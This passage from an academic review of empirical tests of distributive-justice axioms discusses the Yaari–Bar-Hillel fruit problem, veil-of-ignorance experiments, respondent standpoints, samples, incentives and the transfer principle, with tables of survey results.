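A second case used the same arithmetic for four lung cancer patients with bills of 350, 200, 300 and 150. The government had 500 to give towards these bills. A genetic defect added 50 to the first and second bills, and the choice of an expensive doctor added 150 to the first and third. Together, the axioms require the government to give 150 to each patient with the defect and 100 to each of the others, so that patients pay 200 if they chose the expensive doctor and 50 if they did not. This time 56 per cent chose the division that satisfies both axioms, and 20 per cent chose one that satisfies neither.

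A researcher who had used only one of these cases would have drawn a wrong, or at least hasty, conclusion about the axioms. Schokkaert offers three explanations for the gap. Some students may not think that low intelligence calls for compensation. Some may have worried about incentives despite the instructions, and some may have had real income taxes in mind, which take no account of effort. None of these is an objection to the axioms themselves. A case always tests an axiom together with the researcher's assumptions about how the axiom applies, so a single case is a weak test.

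### General questions and concrete cases

Researchers can instead state the axiom as a general sentence and ask whether people accept it. This avoids the distractions of a particular setting, but respondents will probably think of their own examples, and the researchers will not know which ones.

A concrete case gives everyone the same example to consider, but its setting can affect their answers. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) point out that fairness plays a different role in markets than in strategic situations, and that it may matter whether people can divide the goods. Even small changes to the setting can matter. *Preferences over the Fair Division of Goods*, a working paper by Hurley, Buckley and colleagues (2009), compares judgements about dividing pills and apples. Both goods improved the recipients' health, but respondents tied the fair division of pills somewhat more closely to how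 much each person would benefit.

Researchers who write cases try to rule out irrelevant reasons by stipulation. In Yaari and Bar-Hillel's fruit problem, the two recipients care only about the vitamin in the fruit, both know all the facts, and they cannot trade afterwards. Without the ban on trade, a respondent might favour an equal split only because the recipients could improve on it themselves. Each stipulation makes an answer easier to interpret but the story less like situations the respondent has encountered.

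Theorists who rely on their own intuitions face the same difficulty. Schokkaert notes that they like stories about survivors in a lifeboat or sons who divide an inheritance. People judge differently in close families than among business partners, so their judgment about the sons may depend more on the family setting than on the axiom. A researcher who tests an axiom in several settings can at least see how much the setting matters.

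### Numbers and words

Researchers can describe a division of goods by its quantities or by the principle behind it. In *Judgments regarding the fair division of goods*, Hurley, Buckley and colleagues (2011) compared the two by describing divisions in numbers alone, in words alone, or in both. The divisions followed five principles: equal division, maximin, the greatest total benefit, equal benefit, and division according to relative need.

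With numbers alone, the answers resembled those in earlier studies. With words alone, support shifted noticeably, especially towards the greatest total benefit. With both, the answers were closer to those for numbers alone. This pattern fits the hypothesis that respondents did not fully understand how the principles related to the quantities. If so, someone who chose "the greatest total benefit" in words may not have accepted the division that produces it. A utilitarian might reply that people who see numbers lose sight of the principle. The answers to the combined version count somewhat against this, because that version also stated the principle, though the numbers may still have held respondents' attention.

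Amiel and Cowell used both forms in their study of income distributions. They gave students lists of incomes and then a sentence stating the axiom, and support for the axiom differed between the two. When this happens, neither figure alone measures how many people accept the axiom, and a researcher who used only one form would not discover the difference.

### One version for each group

Researchers also have to decide whether to show each respondent every version of a case. Schokkaert describes a study he did with Overlaet in which different groups of students read different versions of a case about two glassblowers, John and Peter, who run a business together and need each other to run it. John takes 500,000 Belgian francs a year from the business and Peter takes 400,000. In one version, John earns more because he works five days a week and Peter works four. In another, John is more gifted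 and could earn more elsewhere. After a year, the business has made a further 90,000 francs. Dividing this in proportion to their incomes gives John 50,000, and dividing it equally gives him 45,000.

When John worked longer, 82.5 per cent of the students chose the proportional division and 15 per cent the equal one. When he was more gifted, 36.6 per cent chose the proportional division and 51.2 per cent the equal one. If students are randomly assigned to versions, a difference this large must come from the wording. No student saw both versions, so none could have guessed that the study was about effort and talent and answered accordingly.

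The drawback is that no individual responds to both versions. Even so, if the groups were alike, at least 46 per cent of such students (82.5 minus 36.6) would choose the proportional division for effort but not for talent. This design cannot show whether those students, if they saw both versions, would defend the difference or regard one of their answers as a mistake. Showing everyone every version can settle this, but people may then answer the later versions so as to appear consistent.

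Schokkaert and Overlaet also turned the profit into a loss of the same size. The formal problem stayed the same, but when John worked longer hours, only 41 per cent now wanted to share the loss in proportion, and 49 per cent wanted to share it equally. This suggests that a rule for sharing gains may not suit losses, which a theorist might have overlooked.

### The fruit problem

Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. Both men want as much of the vitamin as possible.

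An equal split gives each man 600 milligrams, but it wastes the six avocados in Jones's share. Suppose instead that Smith gets all the avocados and Jones gets g grapefruit. The amounts of vitamin are then:

Jones: 100g

Smith: 50 · (12 − g) + 50 · 12 = 1,200 − 50g

Maximin makes the smaller of these amounts as large as possible. Jones's amount rises with g and Smith's falls, so the smaller one is largest when they are equal, at g = 8, where each man gets 800 milligrams. The total, 1,200 + 50g, rises with every grapefruit that goes to Jones, so a utilitarian gives him all 12. Jones then gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith gets 600.

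Yaari and Bar-Hillel also considered several forms of bargaining. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what they would have if they failed to agree. If they would have nothing, this rule again gives Jones every grapefruit, since 1,200 × 600 is 720,000 while 800 × 800 is 640,000. If they would get the equal split, the rule gives Jones nine grapefruit.

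The nine rules in the study lead to four different divisions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel listed these four and added the equal split, which none of the rules produces in this case. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, aged 18 to 23, who found the question at the end of their entrance examination. Each respondent answered one version in five minutes, with the amounts of vitamin printed beside the divisions. The table also gives the results for two other versions, in which tastes or beliefs replace needs.

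| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin (Jones, Smith) | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit (maximin) | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
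| 12 grapefruit (utilitarian) | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

When the men differed in their needs, 82 per cent of respondents chose the maximin division and only 2 per cent chose the utilitarian one. Yaari and Bar-Hillel obtained very similar results from relaxed lecture audiences and from professional economists. The examination setting is therefore unlikely to explain the result, even though people taking an examination may look for a correct answer and two equal amounts of 800 look like one.

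The 82 per cent may not all have been following maximin. Someone who wanted the two amounts to be equal, and as high as possible, would choose the same division, and so would a sufficiently strong prioritarian. Under the Atkinson formula, applied to the milligrams of vitamin, the best division gives Jones all 12 grapefruit when e = 1, and his share falls towards eight as e rises. Among the five divisions on the list, the one that gives him eight is best for every e above about 7.8.

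A rival bargaining rule, which Raiffa sketched and Kalai and Smorodinsky later axiomatised, also gives Jones eight grapefruit. It gives each man vitamin in proportion to the most he could get from the fruit. To separate this rule from maximin, Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered the vitamin Smith gets from each fruit to 20 milligrams. Maximin now gives Jones four grapefruit, so that each man gets 400 milligrams, whereas the bargaining rule still gives Jones eight. Of 146 new respondents, 82 per cent chose four and 7 per cent chose eight.

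Fewer respondents chose the maximin division when Smith's figure fell to 9.1 milligrams. That division gives Jones two grapefruit and leaves each man with about 200 milligrams, though Jones could have had 1,200. Of 52 respondents, 38 per cent still chose it, and 27 per cent gave Jones six grapefruit and Smith the rest. The sample was small, but the drop was large. People seem willing to give up a good deal of Jones's health for Smith's, but not an unlimited amount. Testing only the original version would have made maximin look far more secure than it is.

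### Options that no theory recommends

The equal split was worth including because a third of those who read the version about beliefs chose it, even though no rule recommended it when the men differed in their needs. If the list had contained only the theories' recommendations, these people would have had to write in their own answer or choose a division they thought unjust. Some would probably have chosen the maximin division, which would have overstated support for maximin.

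Respondents could also write in a division of their own, but they hardly ever did. This suggests that the lists were adequate, since respondents evidently used the option when they needed it rather than ignoring it. When Yaari and Bar-Hillel mistakenly printed an unsuitable list for one question, a majority of respondents wrote in a division that was not on it.

Schokkaert and Devooght took a similar precaution. Their table for the four workers included proportional and fully equal divisions, which many people favour although Fleurbaey's account does not support them. Three quarters of the students preferred a division that satisfied neither of his two axioms, which the study could not have found if it had offered only divisions that satisfied at least one.

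### From needs to tastes and beliefs

In the version about tastes, Jones likes grapefruit and will pay up to a dollar a pound for them, but detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. They are in the same tax bracket, so what they will pay should reflect how much they like the fruit rather than how rich they are. The calculation is the same as before, with willingness to pay in place of vitamins. Support for the maximin division nevertheless fell from 82 to 28 per cent, and support for the utilitarian division rose from 2 to 35 per cent.

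Yaari and Bar-Hillel also lowered the price Smith would pay to 20 cents. The arithmetic matches the version in which he gets 20 milligrams of vitamin from each fruit, where 82 per cent of respondents compensated him by leaving Jones only four grapefruit. When the question was about tastes, 6 per cent of 102 respondents did so, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. Most people apparently think that a man has a claim to more food if his body makes poor use of it, but not if he is merely less keen on it.

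In the version about beliefs, Jones thinks that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith thinks that each fruit contains 50, and nobody knows the truth. A given fruit contains the same amount whichever man eats it, which is an argument for the equal split. But just over half of the respondents gave Jones eight grapefruit, so that each man would believe he was getting 800 milligrams.

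Both men would be happier if Jones got nine grapefruit and Smith got the rest, so the equal split goes against both their wishes. This defect has nothing to do with beliefs about vitamins, so Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote another case without it. An estate is worth 1,000 dollars, but one heir is convinced that it is worth 1,200 and the other 800. The heirs do not speak to each other, and neither will learn what the other received. If the executor gives the first heir 600 and the second 400, each will think he got exactly half. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent preferred 500 each and 48 per cent preferred 600 and 400. More people ignored beliefs here than in the fruit problem, but these answers came from audiences at lectures and seminars, so the change of case may not be the only reason.

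### What the answers imply for welfarism

If x is the number of grapefruit a man receives and y the number of avocados, Jones's benefit is 100x and Smith's is 50x + 50y in all three versions of the fruit problem. If these formulas measure well-being, a welfarist, who considers only well-being, must recommend the same division in each version. Schokkaert regards the difference in answers between the needs and tastes versions as the study's most important and robust finding, more so than the popularity of any one rule. This seems right, because the examination, the time limit and the list of options were the same for both versions. They may have affected how many people chose a given division, but they cannot explain the difference between versions.

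A welfarist can still object to the formulas. A dollar's worth of liking for grapefruit may not be as much well-being as 100 milligrams of a vitamin, and people may judge health differently because it does more for a person's life. If so, the two versions differ in well-being. The version about beliefs is even weaker evidence, because a welfarist who counts the vitamin people actually get, rather than what they think they get, has good reason to treat it differently.

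Yaari and Bar-Hillel had a further case that avoids most of this objection, since it concerns only needs. Each grapefruit now contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F and each avocado 100 milligrams of vitamin G. Jones needs F, but his body uses half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F. Smith needs only G. Every useful milligram that Jones gains costs Smith half a milligram, exactly as in the original problem, so the two men can reach the same pairs of benefits. Yet of 110 respondents, only 37 per cent chose 800 for each man, and 38 per cent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, which had attracted 2 per cent before. (The list lacked the option of 900 and 750 by mistake, but only 8 per cent had chosen that in the original problem.)

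In the popular new division, each man gets six avocados, the only fruit they both need, and Jones gets the grapefruit, which are of no use to Smith. Respondents may have chosen it because they wanted to share the contested fruit equally, and no welfarist rule can represent that reason.

A theorist could try using a separate rule for each kind of problem, such as maximin for needs and the utilitarian sum for tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubt that needs and tastes can be reliably told apart. They cite Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. It is hard to say whether he has a need or a taste, and most real problems mix the two. Separate rules also would not help with the two vitamin cases, since both concern needs.

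### Separating the sum from the product

In the original fruit problem, the utilitarian sum and Nash's product are highest for the same division, so people's answers can't show which rule they prefer. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) looked for cases where the two rules lead to different choices. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals, which would affect three groups of equal size. They had to choose the "best compromise". A proposal might shorten the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, lower the cost of a visit, or add years of life.

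In one set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. Suppose one proposal saves the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars on a medical visit, and another saves each of them 51. The first proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201, because the benefit of 1 keeps the first proposal's product low. The sum and product rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, so researchers would have learned little about which rule people prefer from most questions picked at random.

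The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with 102 in each of four conditions. One group saw only the numbers. The other three also saw a chart in which the area of a proposal's bars represents the sum, a chart in which the volume of a box represents the product, or both charts. Each participant answered four scenarios. The last column of the table covers scenarios in which the two rules agree, which served as a check.

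| Charts | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third proposal | Chose the proposal both rules favour, where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

The product beat the sum in every condition, and by the widest margin with the area chart, even though that chart should if anything have favoured the sum. The results without charts are less clear. More of those participants chose the proposal that neither rule supports than chose the sum's. Even where the rules agreed, only 42 per cent chose the proposal that both favour, compared with the third expected from guessing. Nine numbers at once were probably too many. The answers are more orderly with charts, but the participants were an unusual group, since only 646 of 3,239 candidates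 had passed the qualifying test, which was largely about reading such charts.

The check is also useful because a respondent can side with a rule where the rules disagree without following it in general. Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. Without a description of the rules, GPT-4 chose the proposal that the product favours in 63 of 72 answers where the rules disagreed, but it chose the proposal that both favour in only 16 of 40 where they agreed.

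The choice of 1, 51 and 101 also limits what the results can show. With these three values and equal groups, the product ranks all possible proposals in the same order as leximin, the tie-breaking version of maximin, so a vote for the product was also a vote for leximin. The same problem arises with a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. Moore and colleagues found that participants preferred the product to this rule whenever the two rankings differed, but they never differed when inequality had a weight of 0.2 or 0.3.

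They also ran scenarios with benefits between 1 and 101, which can separate these rules, and report that the product again did better than the sum. It also did better than maximin in a comparison that used both sets of scenarios. This is some evidence for the product itself, though in the fruit problem only 2 per cent chose the product's division and 82 per cent chose maximin's. The studies differ in so many ways, including whether the question was about a compromise or a just division, that neither result refutes the other.

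It is also doubtful that the participants rejected utilitarianism. Multiplying the benefits ranks proposals in the same order as adding their logarithms, which is the ranking given by the Atkinson function with e = 1. A utilitarian who thinks that each further dollar does a group less good could use that function too. Moore and colleagues treat the benefits as utilities, but participants may not have.

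The product also depends on the baseline from which amounts are measured. Suppose each group already had 50 units of whatever the proposals provide. The groups would then have 51, 151 and 151 units under the first proposal and 101 each under the second. The product of these totals would favour the first proposal, by 1,162,851 to 1,030,301, and the sum would still favour it too. A social welfare function usually ranks final positions, but participants read only about improvements, so their answers support the product of gains, not the product of final positions. A follow-up could state both the gains and the final positions. It could also include a choice such as (40, 90, 90) against (50, 50, 50), where the sum and the product favour the first option and leximin favours the second.

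## Choosing the standpoint and the respondents

People judge a distribution of income differently when one of the incomes will be theirs. A researcher who wants to compare (10, 20, 60) with (16, 20, 40) can ask the question in three ways. She can ask a spectator which distribution is better for three strangers. She can tell the respondent that he will receive one of the three incomes, with an equal chance of each, which puts him behind a veil of ignorance. Or she can tell him that he will be the richest of the three. He then has a known stake, and may choose the first distribution simply because he prefers 60 to 40.

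Respondents who know their own stake can answer very differently from those who don't. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch 2008) describes a 1979 experiment by Curtis in which people divided three dollars between the higher and the lower scorer in a test of motor skill. Of those who knew which scorer they were, 13 per cent chose the division that maximin requires, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not know.

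Schokkaert and Tarroux explain why a spectator's choice is better evidence of ethical preferences. Suppose that a person values an outcome x at

v(x) = u(own income) + α · w(x)

where w is her ethical ranking of outcomes and α is the weight she gives it. A spectator's own income is the same whatever she chooses, so only w can make a difference. However selfish she is, her choice reveals her ethical ranking as long as α is above zero. Behind a veil, the first term remains in the form of a gamble. Wolf and Lenger (2013), in *Choosing Inequality*, accordingly distinguish "veiled stakeholders" from the impartial observers of Adam Smith, who have nothing to gain or lose.

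### Why Harsanyi and Rawls expected different choices

The economist John Harsanyi, writing in the 1950s, assumed that a person behind the veil has an equal chance of every position and maximises expected utility. With n positions, the value of a distribution to her is

EU = (1/n) · (u₁ + … + uₙ)

For a fixed number of people, this ranks distributions by total utility, so Harsanyi's chooser decides as a utilitarian would.

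Rawls's veil is thicker, since the chooser does not know how likely each position is. In Wolf and Lenger's illustration of his reasoning, someone who might turn out to be a slave cannot rationally agree to slavery, however much the slaveholders gain. Rawls concluded that people behind the veil would protect the worst position, as maximin does. Utilitarians replied that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose this way. With two positions, for instance, a follower of maximin prefers 11 in both to 10 in one and a million in the other.

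Both arguments depend on how the chooser regards risk, which makes ethical preferences hard to measure. A wholly self-interested person behind the veil whose utility is the logarithm of her income ranks (16, 20, 40) above (10, 20, 60). The Atkinson formula with e = 1 gives the same ranking, but here e measures her caution about her own income. A spectator who gives extra weight to the worse off, also with e = 1, makes the same choice for a different reason.

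Some theorists do not regard this as a flaw. *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017) accepts that individual preferences behind the veil settle questions of distribution, and derives extra weight for the worse off from a principle about risk-taking. On that view, attitude to risk is part of the evidence. A defender would still have to show that people's attitude to a gamble in a survey is the one they ought to have when choosing for a whole society.

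### Comparing spectators with people behind the veil

Harsanyi thought that an uninvolved judge and a person with an equal chance of every position could both assess social welfare. *To be or not to be involved* (Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner 2006; final version 2009) tested whether people give the same answers from both standpoints. Respondents compared pairs of income distributions for an imaginary country with five regions, each with a different income. One version of the questionnaire asked them to judge as outside observers. The other asked them to imagine living in one of the regions, with an equal chance of each.

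In general, the observers respected the transfer principle more often than the people behind the veil. Researchers who use choices behind the veil to measure ethical preferences would therefore underestimate support for the principle. In the 2006 version, Amiel and colleagues describe systematic differences that hold across cultural backgrounds, but Schokkaert and Tarroux call the results mixed because students in Israel did not follow the general pattern.

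In *Social Welfare, the Veil of Ignorance and Purely Individual Risk*, Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004) added a third set of questions. Belgian undergraduates compared two firms that each planned to hire 100 new graduates for three types of job with different incomes. Some judged the firms as impartial observers, some chose from behind a veil, and some considered a purely individual risk. The three sets of answers had much in common, but the observers' preferences differed most from the individual risk preferences, and preferences behind the veil lay between the two. One would expect this if people behind a veil think partly about fairness and partly about their own prospects.

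Only 10 to 13 per cent of these students respected the axioms of expected utility theory. Harsanyi's argument depends on those axioms to get from the veil to utilitarianism. He was describing a rational chooser, so the figure does not by itself refute him. But researchers cannot simply assume that people behind a veil maximise expected utility and use that assumption to infer their utilities from their answers. Bosmans and Schokkaert also tried a rival model in which the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, but it explained the answers no better.

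The two standpoints also produce different answers outside universities and on questions about health. Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán surveyed 300 people from the general population around Barcelona about the value of avoiding various states of health. Respondents who chose as spectators which patients to treat gave more importance to preventing deaths than respondents behind a veil did. The gap is not always large. When Traub and colleagues had German students rank distributions in a laboratory, spectators' rankings satisfied the transfer principle only about four percentage points more often than rankings made behind a veil.

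### Separating fairness from caution

The most direct way to find out what the veil adds is to offer the same amounts as a private gamble. Hörisch did this with 167 students at the University of Mannheim, in an experiment she published in 2010 under the name Schildberg-Hörisch. One position had 12 units of money and the other had none. Each student decided how many units to transfer to the poorer position, and half of every transfer was lost. Transferring eight units made the positions equal, with four units each, but lowered the average payoff from six units to four.

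Each student made this decision in two of three versions. In the first, she knew that she held the richer position and that another student held the poorer one. In the second, chance would put her in one position and another student in the other. In the third, she faced the same gamble, but nobody held the other position and nobody would receive that position's money. The table gives the average number of units transferred.

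| Version | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known richer position | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Veil of ignorance | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Private gamble | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |

Students transferred more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew their position, but most of that increase also appears in the private gamble, where fairness could not affect their choices. Women accounted for the remaining difference. Of the 131 students who faced both the veil and the gamble, 44 per cent transferred the same amount in each, 35 per cent transferred more behind the veil and 21 per cent transferred less. This last group accepted more inequality when the money went to somebody than when nobody received it.

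Full equality was chosen by 14 per cent of students behind the veil and 4 per cent in the gamble. Hörisch concludes that a person can favour maximin's choice without being infinitely risk-averse, because a concern for equality can also lead her to it. The argument is sound, but a vote for equality in this experiment is weak evidence of maximin, because students could transfer only whole units and, under the Atkinson formula, even a self-interested person with an e of 4 would transfer eight.

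A later experiment, *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept About Risk in Loss Contexts?*, adapted the design to losses. Choices behind the veil were again more equal than choices about private risk, but this time the two kinds of choice differed among men as well. The men's results in Mannheim therefore can't be assumed to hold for men in general.

Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, compared the same three situations with 192 students at the University of Alicante. In each of 24 rounds, a student chose among four pairs of prizes. They assumed that, behind the veil and in the private lottery, students valued a pair at its average minus γ times its standard deviation, so a higher γ means more dislike of unequal prizes. They estimated γ at 0.347 behind the veil and 0.316 in the lottery, a difference that was not statistically significant.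 With a known position, where a student's own prize replaces the average, the estimate was 0.267. Frignani and Ponti concluded that risk aversion alone could explain the choices behind the veil.

An earlier version of the paper (Frignani and Ponti 2008) reached the opposite conclusion, reporting a significant difference between the veil and the lottery. The two versions measure the spread of the prizes on different scales. When the earlier figures are converted to the later scale, the estimate for the veil is 0.347 in both versions, but the estimate for the lottery rises from 0.242 to 0.316. The conclusion that the veil is only about risk therefore depends on an estimate from 48 students that changed considerably between drafts.

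These estimates also compare different groups of students, so they cannot show how many individuals treat the two situations alike. Heufer and colleagues (2018) therefore gave each of 92 students at Xiamen University 40 private gambles and 40 divisions behind a veil. On average, the students assigned 27 to 28 per cent of the total payoff to the lower position in both tasks, but individuals differed. For 51 students, the researchers could not distinguish the choices behind the veil from the gambles. Another 24 assigned more to the poor person than to the unlucky outcome, and 17 assigned less.

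For more than half of these students, then, the veil revealed no more than a private gamble would have. They may still have considered fairness, since a person's ethical view may happen to match her attitude to risk. Harsanyi would even expect the two to match. The result is a problem mainly for researchers who want to measure ethical preferences separately from attitudes to risk, and they should use a veil only with a matching gamble.

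### Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups

Rawls imagined people behind the veil reaching an agreement, whereas participants in all these experiments chose alone. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, with colleagues, had groups discuss principles of distribution behind a veil before deciding. In a 1987 study, each group could choose to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing everybody a minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. All 27 groups reached agreement, and 25 chose the average with a guaranteed minimum. Of the 149 participants, 109 preferred that principle. According to Hörisch, no group chose to maximise the lowest income.

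This is good evidence against the prediction that people behind a veil will settle on maximin. It is less clear how much the groups disagreed with Rawls, because what their principle recommends depends on where the floor is. With a floor of 12, it excludes (10, 20, 60) and selects (16, 20, 40), as maximin does. With a floor of 8, it permits both distributions and selects (10, 20, 60), as maximizing the average would.

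The groups refused to leave the worst position to chance, which fits the reasoning behind Rawls's example of slavery, and their unanimity fits his idea that people could agree. The result is harder to reconcile with prioritarianism, because above the floor the principle gives no extra weight to poorer people, while an Atkinson function with e above zero gives them extra weight at every level of income.

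The experiment does not clearly refute Rawls. Unlike Rawls's chooser, participants in any laboratory know their sex and abilities, as Hörisch points out. They were also deciding about modest sums, whereas Rawls was concerned with liberty and a person's prospects over a whole life, where a bad outcome may be intolerable. His claim was about what it is rational to choose, and groups can choose badly. The 149 participants also discussed the question together, so their choices were not independent, and a principle that combines a floor with a high average is an obvious compromise.

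The preference for a floor does not seem to depend on people believing they will earn what they get. Wolf and Lenger ran a similar experiment in which participants' incomes depended partly on effort but largely on an "inherited" amount. Participants also accepted stark inequality as long as there was a generous floor. Many leaned towards equality, but complete equality never lasted.

### Students and the wider public

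Most of this evidence comes from students, who are easy to recruit. Schokkaert and Tarroux also see an advantage in using students, since they can follow complicated questions that researchers could hardly ask the general population. Heufer's students, for example, compared 80 gambles and divisions, which requires patience and some ease with numbers. Students are an adequate sample for finding out whether choices behind the veil can ever differ from choices made as a spectator.

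They are much less suitable for estimating how common a view is, and Hörisch's results show how the make-up of a sample can affect the conclusion. Behind the veil, 91 of her respondents were men and 40 were women. Over the whole sample, the average transfer was about 0.4 units higher than in the private gamble. If both versions had had equal numbers of men and women, who behaved as the actual respondents did, the difference would have been about 0.7. Almost two thirds of her students were studying economics as a major or minor, which might have taught them to value a high total. This apparently had little effect, since the amounts they transferred did not differ significantly from those of the other students.

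A broader sample can give very different results. Müller and Renes (2017) studied a large and varied group of Germans and found that 50 per cent chose the equal allocation, 40 per cent the maximin one and 10 per cent the one with the highest total. Behind the veil of ignorance in Hörisch's study, 14 per cent of the students chose equality and 27 per cent chose the highest total. The studies differ in more than their samples, so comparing them does not measure the effect of using students, but the difference in results does make it risky to generalise from students.

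Respondents from one country also cannot represent people in others. Almås and colleagues (2020) asked Norwegians and Americans, as spectators, to divide money between pairs of workers who had completed small tasks online. When chance had given six dollars to one worker and nothing to the other, about 80 per cent of the Norwegians divided the money equally, compared with 55 per cent of the Americans.

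Schokkaert and Tarroux recommend that future studies use representative samples more often, which the internet has made practical. It makes sense to develop the questions first with students, who will put up with long and difficult versions, and then give the clearest ones to a representative sample. A larger sample will not help if the simplified questions no longer distinguish between the theories.

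### Hypothetical questions and paid choices

Economists have traditionally distrusted answers that have no consequences for the respondent. This distrust is reasonable when the aim is to predict behaviour, but a study of ethical preferences tries to remove self-interest, and payment can bring it back. Paying someone behind a veil of ignorance gives her a reason to think carefully about the gamble, but not necessarily about fairness.

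Real recipients offer a better kind of incentive. In the usual design, a spectator receives a fixed payment and divides real money among other participants, so her choice affects their earnings but not her own. Traub and colleagues selected one participant to decide for five others and made her visible to them to strengthen her sense of responsibility. A critic can still object that a spectator has no financial reason to answer truthfully, but no payment scheme could give her one, because nobody can check her answer against her real ethical view.

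Charité and colleagues found that spectators redistributed less between real recipients when the recipients knew what they had originally been given. The spectators apparently expected people to resent a loss more than they would welcome a gain. That may be a reasonable moral concern, but an Atkinson function depends only on final incomes. A researcher who wants to test only the function should therefore not tell recipients their starting amounts.

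It is hard to say how much payment changes the answers. In Hörisch's paid experiment, 14 per cent chose the maximin division behind the veil. In an unpaid study by Mitchell and colleagues, between 65 and 83 per cent favoured the same principle, but participation was compulsory and the researchers also varied how far incomes reflected merit. Laboratory payments are also small. Frignani and Ponti's students earned about 12 euros on average, and willingness to gamble with that amount is weak evidence of willingness to gamble with a lifetime's income. A questionnaire can describe lifetime incomes, although respondents will not receive them.

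Schokkaert and Tarroux add that laboratories have their own norms, such as that participants are there to earn as much money as possible. Participants may therefore value a high total payoff more than they would in society, even when deciding for others. Hypothetical surveys and paid experiments have different weaknesses, so a result found in both deserves more confidence than a result found in only one.

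### Matching the standpoint to the model

The standpoint should depend on how the model's defenders justify the model. Prioritarians usually present a social welfare function as an impartial ranking of outcomes, so respondents should judge it as spectators. If the researcher instead puts respondents behind a veil of ignorance and they choose the more equal distribution, she may mistake their caution about risk for agreement with prioritarianism. She can put hypothetical questions to a large sample of spectators and repeat a few of them in a smaller experiment with real recipients.

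A veil of ignorance is appropriate when the justification appeals to what people would choose for themselves, as Harsanyi's and Rawls's do. Researchers should tell respondents the probability of occupying each position when testing Harsanyi's argument, but not when testing Rawls's. Respondents were given the probabilities in almost all the laboratory experiments that Schokkaert and Tarroux review, so these experiments test Harsanyi's argument more directly than Rawls's. In both tests, the same respondents should also face a private gamble with the same amounts and the same information about probabilities, so that researchers can see whether people choose differently when the outcome also affects others.

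If a theorist claims that the two standpoints are equivalent, the researcher should use both. A persistent difference in how people respond from each is evidence against that claim, so the researcher should not hide it by averaging the responses.

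## Working out what a rejected axiom means

Amiel and Cowell (1999) asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel to compare two economic programmes in an imaginary country, where five people were alike in everything except income. Their incomes would be 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 under the first programme, and 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13 under the second. The transfer principle ranks the second higher because it in effect moves one unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4. The students were asked which programme would make the community better off, and could mark the two as equally good. Only 47 per cent gave the answer the principle requires, and 33 per cent agreed with the principle when they later read it in words. Monotonicity was supported by 54 per cent when tested with numbers and 55 per cent when stated in words.

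Schokkaert and Tarroux call this lack of support very robust, since other researchers have found much the same. But the percentages alone are not enough to tell what the students objected to. A student could have given the same answer because they misread the question, were thinking about well-being, or disagreed with the principle.

### Who gives and who receives

Before the transfer, neighbouring incomes in Alfaland are three units apart. Afterwards the gaps, from the bottom up, are 4, 1, 4 and 3. The second and third poorest people are now closer together, but the poorest person is further behind the next poorest. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that many respondents focused on this last gap. If so, they cared about the poorest person's distance from the next poorest in particular, because the poorest person's average distance from the other four is the same under both programmes.

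This explanation implies that support should be higher when the poorest person receives the money. *Does the Gini index represent* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) reports a study in which Amiel and Cowell asked 587 students in seven countries to compare the incomes (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) with several alternatives and say which distribution was more unequal. Each alternative in the table differs from the original by a transfer of one unit.

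| Incomes after the transfer | Who pays | Who receives | Saw less inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 9, 20, 29) | Richest | Poorest | 74% |
| (2, 6, 9, 20, 29) | Richest | Second poorest | 61% |
| (2, 6, 9, 19, 30) | Second richest | Second poorest | 48% |
| (2, 6, 8, 20, 30) | Middle person | Second poorest | 40% |

The transfer principle treats all four as reductions in inequality. Only 17 per cent of the students agreed with it on all six questions of this kind.

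An Atkinson function with e above zero cannot reproduce this pattern, because separability means that its ranking of a transfer does not depend on anyone else's income. A researcher could test separability by repeating the Alfaland question with the other three incomes at 10, 13 and 16, so that the person who gains is now the poorest. A respondent who rejects the original transfer but accepts this one objects to ignoring other people's incomes, and has no general objection to helping those who have less.

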